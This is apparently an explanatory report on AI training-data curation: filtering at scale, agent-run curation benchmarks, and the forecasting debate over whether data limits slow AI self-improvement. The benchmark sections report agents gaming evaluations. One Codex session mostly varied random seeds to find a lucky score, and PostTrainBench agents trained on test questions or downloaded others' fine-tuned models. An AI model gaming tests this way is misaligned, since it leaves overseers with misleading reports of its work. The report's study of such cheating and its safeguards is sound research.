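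Shuffled text did harm predictions of a document's first token. At that point, the model has no context to distinguish a normal document from a shuffled one, so its prediction has to allow for both. After a few words, there is enough context to distinguish them, and the model can predict normal text without using what it learned from shuffled documents.

Mohri and colleagues show a similar effect mathematically in a much simpler model. Suppose a dataset contains several unrelated tasks, and a linear model can represent only *r* independent patterns. The lowest possible error is

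$$\sum_{j > r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the importance of pattern *j*, in descending order. If the patterns have importances of 9, 4 and 1, a model with room for two has an extra error of 1, while a model with room for three has none. Junk data adds patterns, which can push useful ones out of a small model but not out of a model with room for everything. This explains why junk might stop being harmful, but not why it might help.

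False information is different because a larger model can learn it more accurately. In a second simplified model, suppose a share *P* of the relevant text gives the right answer, and let *q* be the share of wrong text a filter keeps divided by the share of right text it keeps. Filtering then reduces the loss on the right answer by

$$-\log\big(P + (1 - P)\,q\big)$$

If half the text is right and the filter removes half of the wrong text but none of the right text, then *q* = 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.29. If 95% of the text is already right, the same filter lowers the loss by only 0.025. A filter that keeps 1% of the right text and 2% of the wrong text would raise the loss in both cases.

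The researchers tested which case was closer to the crawl by searching it for documents with keywords from exam questions and using a language model to check whether these supported or contradicted the correct answers. In the four subjects they report, including astronomy and medical genetics, supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. Exam subjects may attract less misinformation than topics such as diets or elections, so the result may not apply to the whole crawl.

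### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ operations

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with a crawl of 240 trillion, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossover moves as the pool grows. They used pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the only filter in this comparison was the RefinedWeb rules. For each pool and model size, they recorded how long a model had to train on unfiltered text to beat the best result from filtered text.

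With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text won after about one epoch on the 670-million-token pool, three on a 2-billion-token pool and ten on a 10-billion-token pool. Larger pools therefore required both more tokens and more epochs. Larger models needed fewer epochs, while a model with only 80 million parameters never did better with unfiltered text on the largest pool.

They then predicted the crossover for the entire crawl in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the DeepSeek V4 model, and the other assuming four epochs. In both cases, the relationship between pool size and compute was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and they predicted that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake the RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ operations.

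The two predictions describe very different training runs. With 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 42 epochs, while four epochs would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement about total compute is some evidence for the estimate, but both calculations use the same small experiments, so any error in those experiments would affect both.

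Those experiments are far smaller than the case they are used to predict. The full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool. On that pool, the 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossover after about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the prediction is more than a billion times higher. Some of the crossovers used to fit the curves are also extrapolated, because the researchers stopped those runs before unfiltered text had pulled ahead.

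The full crawl also contains a larger share of duplicates than a small sample, so it has less new text than its size suggests. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their general conclusion. But there is evidence that repetition does more damage in larger models, so the duplicates could at least delay the crossover.

Using loss as the main measure also limits the conclusion. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a quality filter can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text, so training on unfiltered text could give a lower loss but a model that answers fewer questions correctly. Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on three question-answering benchmarks and saw roughly the same pattern as for loss, but the results were noisy.

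*Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in existing models that were trained further on a language they had hardly seen. Filtering for educational value consistently improved the 7-billion-parameter model, even compared with training on five times as many unfiltered tokens, but gave mixed results for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. This shows that larger models don't always gain less from filtering, though it doesn't refute Mohri and colleagues, who trained from scratch and for many more epochs.

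Even if the extrapolation is right, the threshold is about 2,000 times Mohri and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for frontier pretraining, and ten times the largest run in a forecast they cite for 2030. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited. Before reaching that threshold, a developer who has exhausted the best text can relax the filter in stages. In the small experiments, some looser filters gave the best results at compute levels between those where strict filtering won and those where no filtering won.

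## Can AI agents curate training data on their own?

AI agents can already choose training data, train a model on it, read the results and revise their choice. An agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and write programs. In tests from 2026, the best agents matched good published selection methods. But they mostly made small adjustments to one idea, and their gains in one subject often came with losses in another.

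### Curation-Bench: ten attempts at choosing 10,000 examples

With the methods covered so far, a person still decides which one to try, how to adapt it and when to give up on it. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, built a test called Curation-Bench to find out whether agents can make these decisions. The candidate pool in its main task holds about 665,000 conversations, most of them about an image. The model to improve is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. One attempt works as follows:

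1. The agent inspects the pool and the results of its earlier attempts.
2. It writes a program that selects 10,000 examples, or 1.5% of the pool.
3. An automatic check compares the selection with the test questions and rejects it if they overlap too much.
4. A fixed program fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model for one epoch and measures its average score on eight benchmarks.
5. The agent reads the scores and plans its next attempt.

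The agent can't change the model, the training settings or the tests. Its result is the highest score it reached in ten attempts. The table shows averages over three such sessions for each agent. ICONS and ARDS are published methods for this kind of data. D4 removes near-duplicates and diversifies the selection.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Random 10,000, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
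| D4 | 32.0 |
| DSIR | 32.5 |
| Random 10,000, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| Agent using Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| ARDS | 33.2 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| ICONS | 33.3 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 33.3 |
| LESS | 33.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 33.7 |
| Full pool | 37.1 |

Claude Code's best selection in ten attempts scored 33.7, the same as 100,000 random examples. It is fairer to compare this score with the best of ten random selections than with their average. Scores for random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best of ten would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or nearly 0.5 points, by luck alone. This reduces Claude Code's lead over random selection from 1.8 points to about 1.2.

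The 33.6 for LESS, which selects data by estimated influence, is the average of three runs, not the best of them. Its selection step took about as much compute as ten agent attempts, so a fixed method roughly matched the best agent for the same compute. But the agent can move to a new task with little extra work, whereas Kang and colleagues had to adapt LESS to the task themselves.

The gain varied a lot between tasks. With two other models, and with LLaVA on a different pool, Claude Code beat random selection by only 0.4 points. It did much better at filtering image–caption pairs for pretraining, where its selections gave an average score of 0.166 over 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the strongest existing filter and 0.134 for the full pool.

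### One recorded search

Each session leaves a record of what the agent tried. This one is from Claude Code with no guidance beyond the task. The pool's images come from COCO, Visual Genome, GQA, OCR-VQA and TextVQA, and the last two involve reading text in images.

| Attempt | Selection | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Random | 32.38 | – |
| 1 | Balanced sources, extra text-reading examples, no text-only conversations | 33.06 | Yes |
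| 2 | Balanced sources, longest answers | 32.88 | No |
| 3 | Balanced sources plus 500 text-only conversations | 32.06 | No |
| 4 | 2,000 from each image source | 33.23 | Yes |
| 5 | More Visual Genome and GQA, less COCO and text reading | 32.56 | No |
| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each other source | 33.63 | Yes |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each other source | 32.95 | No |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, 2,250 from each text-reading source | 33.70 | Yes |
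| 9 | 1,500 from COCO, more text reading and Visual Genome | 33.02 | No |
| 10 | 2,000 from COCO, 2,250 each from GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 | Yes |

From the third attempt on, the agent changed only how many examples came from each source. Apart from preferring long answers once, it never tried to identify the most useful examples within a source. Kang and colleagues call such changes local because they stay within one family of strategies.

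Some of these adjustments may have been responses to noise. Attempts 4, 6 and 7 used 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 COCO examples and scored 33.23, 33.63 and 32.95. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the rise of 0.40 could easily be chance. The fall of 0.68 is less likely to be chance, but one run of each mixture isn't enough to rule it out. In a recorded Codex session, three of the ten attempts mainly changed the random seed, which amounts to looking for a seed that scores well by chance.

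### Requiring the agent to use published methods

The researchers then gave Claude Code four kinds of extra instruction. A list of possible strategies and a set of short guides to published methods were optional. The third instruction required the agent to justify every change with evidence from earlier results, and the fourth required it to adapt a specific published method in every attempt. A language model labelled whether each attempt used a new family of strategies.

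| Instructions | Average result | Best session | Attempts with a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional guides to methods | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Evidence required | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Published method required | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

The optional advice changed the agent's plans more than its programs. The agent would mention more ambitious strategies but still adjust source proportions or answer lengths.

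In the session that reached 34.9, the first five methods, including removing near-duplicates and having a language model rate quality, all scored below random selection. For the sixth, the agent computed the untrained model's loss on 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 with the highest loss, which scored 33.71. The agent noticed that two benchmarks had got worse and suspected that some high-loss examples were bad data. Three attempts later, it removed the 5% of examples whose answers had the highest loss, which raised the score to 34.86. The best published method given 100,000 examples scored 34.5.

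An agent free to go back to adjusting proportions might never have got past those five failures. But scores under this rule ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, so three sessions are weak evidence that it raises the average. Codex's score rose from 33.5 to 34.3 under the same rule, which provides some support.

Requiring evidence lowered the average, although the share of attempts with a concrete justification rose from 57% to 91%. One recorded session suggests why. After the agent moved 400 examples from OCR-VQA to TextVQA, the score on one benchmark fell sharply. In its notes, the agent first attributed the drop to having less OCR-VQA data, then two attempts later to having more TextVQA data. It based both explanations on results from single noisy runs. The strict procedures also combine several rules, so it's unclear from the experiment which of them helped or harmed.

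### Longer searches and rewritten examples

When Claude Code had up to 50 attempts instead of ten, its average result kept rising without a clear plateau. With the published-method rule, the best score still came within the first ten attempts, and the extra attempts mostly helped weaker sessions catch up. Part of the rise would happen even if the agent learned nothing, because the best of 50 equally good selections is typically about 0.2 points above the best of ten when scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

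In another experiment, the agent could have a second model rewrite the selected examples. The agent had to study the trained model's wrong answers, identify a type of failure, find related training examples and have them rewritten to address it. Rewriting with fixed templates scored 32.6. With Qwen3.5-9B as the rewriting model, the agent reached 34.1 after 10 attempts and 34.7 after 20. With Gemma3-4B, it reached 32.8 after 10 and 33.6 after 25. The same agent directed both, so the result depends heavily on the rewriting model, which may pass on some of its own knowledge.

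### ParetoRSI-Gym: improving five subjects at once

Developers usually want a model to improve in several subjects together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, test whether agents can do this for mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. The agents start without a candidate pool and search Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models. Each run has five rounds:

1. The agent reads its notes, writes a plan and downloads data.
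2. It chooses up to 40,000 examples, with at most 15 million tokens in total.
3. It chooses some of the training settings and a model to continue from, which can be the original or the result of any earlier round.
4. After fine-tuning, it receives scores in all five subjects and can read the model's wrong answers.
5. It revises its notes for the next round.

The final scores come from separate questions that the agent never sees. The researchers took the round with the best average on the visible tests and measured how much its score changed on the hidden ones. Across three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 2.3 points for Claude Code with Opus 5 and 0.6 points for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. CheetahClaw, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model, had an average loss of 0.3 points.

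The results behind Claude Code's average varied widely by model and subject. About three-quarters of its total gain came from one model, Ministral-3-3B, which improved by 14.8 points in medicine and 12.6 in code but lost 4.3 in mathematics. Qwen3-4B gained 6.9 points in code and lost 4.4 in mathematics. Olmo-3-7B's average barely changed.

One run with Ministral shows how hard it is to keep every gain. The table gives the change in points from the original model's score on the hidden questions.

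| Round | Continued from | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 |
| 2 | Round 1 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 |
| 3 | Round 1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 |
| 4 | Round 3 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 |
| 5 | Original | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 |

After the second round reduced performance in medicine, the agent went back to the first round's model and chose new medical data. The third round then improved performance in all five subjects, but the last two rounds lost the gain in mathematics. The last round had the best visible score in only two of the nine combinations of agent and base model.

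The losses in mathematics may have come from training on short worked solutions. In a run with Olmo, Claude Code first chose short solutions because more of them fit within the token limit. Olmo began to give shorter answers, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent chose long solutions, and the score rose above its starting level with a seventh as many mathematics examples.

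### Choosing data without reading it

In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent never opened a complete training example. It relied on descriptions, statistics and the short previews that came with each download. A preview can be enough to recognise a dataset's format, but probably not to find errors in its answers.

The choice of datasets depended more on the agent than on the model it was improving. The overlap between two runs, measured as the number of datasets used in both divided by the number used in either, averaged 0.24 for runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. It was no higher when the runs shared a base model. Agents also added fewer new datasets with each round.

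The software around the language model also made a large difference. With the same DeepSeek model, the gain was 4.3 points using Codex, 2.6 using Claude Code and 0.2 using CheetahClaw, though each figure comes from a single run.

For comparison, the researchers had an agent find the data and a person decide which examples to use. These are averages over the five subjects on the hidden questions:

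| Base model | Original | Best agent | Human-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

Human supervision produced much better results than agents alone for Ministral, slightly better results for Olmo and about the same results for Qwen. Under supervision, Ministral's mathematics score rose by 27 points, but its science score fell by 8. The agents had only about 30 minutes and $3 of model use per round, so higher limits might narrow the gap.

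### PostTrainBench: one benchmark and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more freedom and a narrower goal. The agent has to improve a small base model's performance on one benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It can use any data and training method, as long as it doesn't train on the test questions or submit a different model.

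In one recorded run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 collected about 203,000 programming examples, but training on them timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then trained again on 30,000, and the trained model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. Compute limits shaped this dataset at least as much as any judgement of quality.

Agents have improved quickly on this test. In March 2026, the best one averaged 23.2 over four base models, compared with 51.1 for the versions that the models' own developers had fine-tuned. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for several base models. The table shows those for Qwen3-4B alone, so its averages aren't directly comparable with the March ones, but the gap to the developer's version is much smaller:

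| Version of Qwen3-4B | Using software tools | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Creative writing | Weighted average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 84.0 | 82.2 | 26.7 | 49.2 | 44.8 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 93.5 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 47.0 | 51.5 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 30.8 |

The base model scored 4.5. A model trained by Codex beat the developer's version at using software tools, but Codex trained a separate model for each test, while the developer's single model has to handle all of them.

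Some systems add more structure to the agent's search. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two that improved PostTrainBench scores. DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative datasets and a record of what worked, and ANDES uses reports on a model's failures to decide what synthetic data to write next. Both systems guide how an agent searches without choosing the data for it, as does the published-method rule in Curation-Bench.

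### Overfitting a dataset to its benchmark

An agent that sees a benchmark score after every attempt can raise that score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The crudest way is to train on the test questions. Rank and colleagues found agents doing this, and also downloading models that others had already fine-tuned. They use a language model to look for such cheating and give any run it flags the base model's score.

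Curation-Bench instead searches each selection for exact copies of test questions and for passages that share most of their eight-word sequences with them. It blocks a selection only if the rate of exact matches for a benchmark reaches 10% or the rate of near-matches reaches 20%. Lower rates trigger at most a warning, so some leaked questions could get through. ParetoRSI-Gym is stricter and rejects any individual example that shares a 13-token sequence with a visible or hidden question. Neither check would reliably catch a reworded or translated question.

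Data can also teach a model the format of a test. In March, the base models in PostTrainBench averaged 7.5 when they answered directly and 18.1 when the prompt included a few solved examples, with no training. Much of the gain from 7.5 to the best agent's 23.2 may therefore come from learning how to present answers, which is useful but adds no knowledge of science or mathematics.

Repeated attempts add another problem, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours datasets that scored well by chance. Text matching can't detect this. The remedy is to take a model trained on the chosen dataset and test it on questions that weren't used to choose the dataset, preferably after retraining with new random seeds. Curation-Bench uses the same eight benchmarks to guide the agent and to report its result, so chance inflates its scores somewhat.

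ParetoRSI-Gym's hidden questions are a better safeguard. In the run the researchers examined most closely, visible and hidden scores generally moved in the same direction, which suggests that the agent wasn't only fitting the visible tests. But only code uses a different benchmark for its hidden questions. In the other four subjects, both sets of questions come from the same benchmark, so a model that has merely learned the format would do better on both. The researchers attribute part of Ministral's gain in medicine to learning the format, because the original model often didn't end its answer with the letter of an option.

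### What OpenAI reports about its own research

These experiments use small models and public data. OpenAI has published figures on how its staff use agents to develop much larger models. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The second and fourth rows below show two more figures from the same study, as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

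| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

None of these categories is data selection. The closest, building training environments, has one of the lowest success rates. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases, one of which combines code and datasets, so it is hard to tell how much of the data work agents do.

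The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, and these may have changed as the agents improved. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore doesn't measure progress on a fixed set of tasks. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The most direct evidence about data is an iXBT report that OpenAI staff still consider themselves better than AI at judging the quality of data, code and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher also claimed to be better at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

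## How much could the limits of data curation slow AI self-improvement?

Limits on data will probably slow AI self-improvement, but nobody has measured by how much. In small experiments, better data has improved pretraining efficiency more than better model design has. If the same is true of the largest models, AI systems that take over AI research will have to keep finding or making better data. Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of good human examples would delay these systems by months or years.

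Self-improvement here means that AI systems do the research behind the next ones. Some forecasters expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up even though the developer gets few new chips.

### Data and model design since 2019

An experiment from September 2026 separated progress in model recipes from progress in datasets. The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (a much larger web dataset filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model). The researchers trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text,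 so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

They express each improvement as a compute multiplier, which is how many times less training compute it needs to reach the same performance. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7. The yearly rates are:

| Change | Multiplier per year | Over six years |
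|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.51 | 12 |
| Model recipe only | 1.24 | 3.6 |
| The two rates multiplied | 1.87 | 43 |
| Both changed together | 1.57 | 15 |

Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 predicts a total gain of 44, but changing the dataset and the recipe together gave only about 15. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in test scores. However, effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. Better data and a better recipe may also fix some of the same weaknesses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap among changes to model design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but the combined changes gave 7.9.

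Most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawls, so the experiment measures the benefit of extracting and filtering text better. Those gains can't continue forever with a fixed stock of web pages. The experiment didn't test synthetic data or examples that developers pay experts to write.

### Would a larger model gain as much from data?

A training run of 10²⁵ operations uses a million times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment. Data could account for a smaller share of progress at that size, for two reasons.

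First, poor text seems to harm small models most, and Mohri and colleagues' larger models eventually did best on unfiltered text. Second, much research on model design makes large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. A change that stops a large run from failing shows no multiplier in a small run that would have succeeded without it.

The choice of tests may also overstate the benefit of better data. The Pile, which includes patents, program code and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Knowledge of patents is unlikely to help with general multiple-choice questions in English, but it may help with other work. The researchers also note that their multipliers for the Pile and one of the model recipes depend on extrapolation, and that they did only limited tuning of the training settings.

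Measurements at larger scales suggest a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite the DCLM experiments, in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. But DCLM-Baseline reportedly gave a tenfold gain, so the estimated role of data depends heavily on which datasets are compared.

### Improvements that need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues studied model design over a longer period. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. To find the sources of that gain, they removed newer components from a small model and measured how much more compute the older version needed. Most components individually reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2, and all of them together reduced it by a factor of less than 10.

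They then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance of model size and training text accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

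These figures are mostly extrapolations, since no model in the comparison had more than 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't compare datasets, so better data could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate.

Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may have been a few ideas becoming more useful as training runs grew. If so, new ideas of this kind would bring smaller gains during a software intelligence explosion, because training runs would grow slowly. They would also be harder to recognise, because an improvement that matters in a training run of 10²⁵ operations may look useless in a small test.

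### Anthropic's figures on training compute

Anthropic's recent models show that capabilities can rise without enormous training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes its record of pretraining loss over time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on the article in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), which says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer.

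Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms, not just more compute, for much of the recent improvement in capabilities. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), he adds that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an important basis for research.

These statements don't settle how much of the progress came from data. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI points out that the term "algorithmic progress" commonly includes better data. He thinks data may account for most of this progress, but he doubts that either data or scale-dependent improvements can explain the whole gain.

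Kaplan's figures also show that a model's capabilities can change a lot after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capabilities that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's capabilities without changing its pretraining loss. A shortage of good web text might therefore matter less than a shortage of tasks, training environments and reliable checkers.

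### What if the gains from data stopped?

Suppose that data and model design would keep improving at the yearly rates from the 2019–2025 experiment, 1.51 and 1.24 times respectively, and that their effects multiply. If automation doubles the pace of one kind of research, a year brings two years' worth of gains, so for data 1.51 becomes 1.51², or 2.28.

| Case | Data, per year | Model, per year | Combined, per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
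|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates continue | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| Data gains stop | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 10.7 |
| Automation doubles the pace for data only | 2.28 | 1.24 | 2.83 | 2.2 |
| Automation doubles the pace for both | 2.28 | 1.54 | 3.51 | 1.8 |
| Data gains stop, and automation doubles the pace for models | 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 5.4 |

In the last row, automation has doubled the speed of research on model design, but overall progress is still slower than before. Model research would have to become about 2.9 times as fast to make up for the lost data gains. Doubling the pace for data alone would speed up overall progress almost as much as doubling it for both.

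The combined rates are probably too high because the measured effects overlap. At the joint rate of 1.57x per year, a tenfold gain would take 5.1 years instead of 3.7. The rates also leave out reinforcement learning and all growth in compute, so the table is useful for comparing cases but not for predicting dates.

Constant rates don't capture the feedback in self-improvement, where better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Forecasters describe this feedback with a number *r*, the returns to research. If *R* is the total research effort so far, doubling it multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2ʳ. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that more efficient software gives the developer proportionally more research labour. Total effort then grows at the rate

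$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{\,r-1}$$

As research accumulates, the growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1. Ho describes the published estimates of *r* as very uncertain, with values on both sides of 1.

In the experiment, data contributed about two-thirds of the yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. If it contributes the same share of *r*, and *r* is 1.5, an end to data gains would lower *r* to about 0.5, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. *r* would have to start at 2.9 or more to stay above 1 without data gains. If data gains continue but each one takes, say, 50% more effort, progress would take longer but *r* would not change, because the extra effort is a constant factor.

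### Past the best human examples

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects the second outcome. His argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on a rough idea he calls the human-quality ceiling, which is the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. An expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design a machine learning experiment would be at this level, and so would an environment in which a model has to rebuild a complex existing program.

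Filtering can't make training data better than the best human work. It removes text that is far worse, while rewriting and similar methods produce more text that is nearly as good. Developers have recently moved closer to that standard by paying experts for demonstrations, including former investment bankers who build financial models. Once AI systems are better researchers than people, they will have to create better examples than any that exist.

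Davidson gives two reasons to think models can produce the data needed to train better models. First, a model can produce a better demonstration by thinking for much longer than usual, and the next model can learn to match that quality with less thinking. Second, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts, for example, already build environments in which models learn to do better than people.

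He accepts that creating data will be harder than collecting it, but he expects the difficulty to be about the same at every later stage. Suppose successive improvements would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months without this difficulty. The table compares a constant handicap with one that doubles at every step.

| Step | No handicap | Each step takes 1.5 times as long | Handicap doubles: 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long |
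|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 18 months |

Progress takes longer but still accelerates with the constant handicap, whereas it doesn't accelerate with the doubling one. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, and nobody has measured whether it does.

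The slowdown might grow as models improve and train on harder problems. Checker errors do the most damage on the hardest problems, so checkers would have to keep getting more accurate. But better models may also build better checkers, which could offset this.

Davidson also mentions evidence that the effect could be small. In many areas, developers have already come close to the human-quality ceiling. If progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the last and most expensive human data may have been less important than it seems.

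### Learning techniques that nobody has written about

New research ideas create a second problem. Current models know a great deal about transformers because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. There is no such material for a technique that an AI invents. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax".

The problem is worst early on. He expects that when AI systems first match human researchers, they will be faster and more numerous but still need many more examples than people do to learn something new. They could then fall behind people again as soon as their own inventions make the human-written material out of date. Adding one technical paper to the next training set wouldn't be enough, since today's models learned about transformers from far more than the original paper.

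A developer could have models write a large and varied collection of explanations and worked examples about the new technique. This would be expensive, and purely synthetic text often works less well than a mixture that includes human writing, of which there would be little for a new technique. The developer could instead avoid unfamiliar techniques, but that might rule out the best ideas.

The slowdown disappears once models can learn from as few examples as people can. Davidson expects AI researchers to work towards this directly, by developing better training methods and improving what a model can learn from the text in its context. He would be surprised if all the data problems together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. Both that figure and the example of steps that take 50% longer are his judgement.

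### When the data doesn't exist

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that AI systems can't become generally superhuman inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed's essay appeared four months before Davidson's, which answers several of the same objections.

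Reed first objects that, for most work, the internet holds descriptions but no record of the work itself. A model can read a great deal of advice about the card game Dominion and write convincingly about strategy without playing it well. Code is an exception because the text is the work. Making models able to learn from fewer examples doesn't help where no examples exist. Reed also doubts that developers have made models much better at learning from fewer examples, since much of the measured progress seems to come from better data.

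Davidson replies that it is enough to automate AI research first. The automated researchers could then invent a method that learns as efficiently as humans do, and people would collect data for other jobs afterwards. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience.

Both sides agree that the data has to come from outside the data centre, but they disagree about how much of it a model would need and how fast companies would provide it. Many companies depend on knowledge that their competitors lack and refuse to let AI developers train on it. Davidson expects developers to pay companies enough to change their minds, or to offer a company a model that its competitors can't use. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed expects deployment to be slow and expensive,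 with each new area requiring its own data.

### When nobody can check success

Reed's second objection is that an AI that uses tests to improve itself may get better only at the tests. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. If the graders are this unreliable for code, they are likely to be even less reliable for tasks like running a company or winning an election. Reed also argues that some information can't exist in advance. Nobody knows whether customers will want a product until someone offers it to them, and a simulation would have to assume the answer.

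For AI research itself, Davidson has a good reply. An AI company can observe where its own systems fail at this work and build training tasks from those failures. The systems can also test many ideas directly by training a model and measuring the result. Reed's objection about markets hardly applies to a question such as which of two datasets gives a lower loss.

The limits of data curation apply more to research judgement. A decision to abandon one line of work for another may take a year to prove right or wrong, and the company never sees what the other choice would have produced. There are few such decisions to learn from, and no automatic test for them.

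The two also disagree about whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere. Davidson points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but that the learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Transformers, developed for text, also work for images and sound. Reed asks how the automated researchers would know which of two learning methods is better without a wide range of real problems to try them on. Davidson suggests developing methods on some digital tasks, testing them on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeating this until a method transfers.

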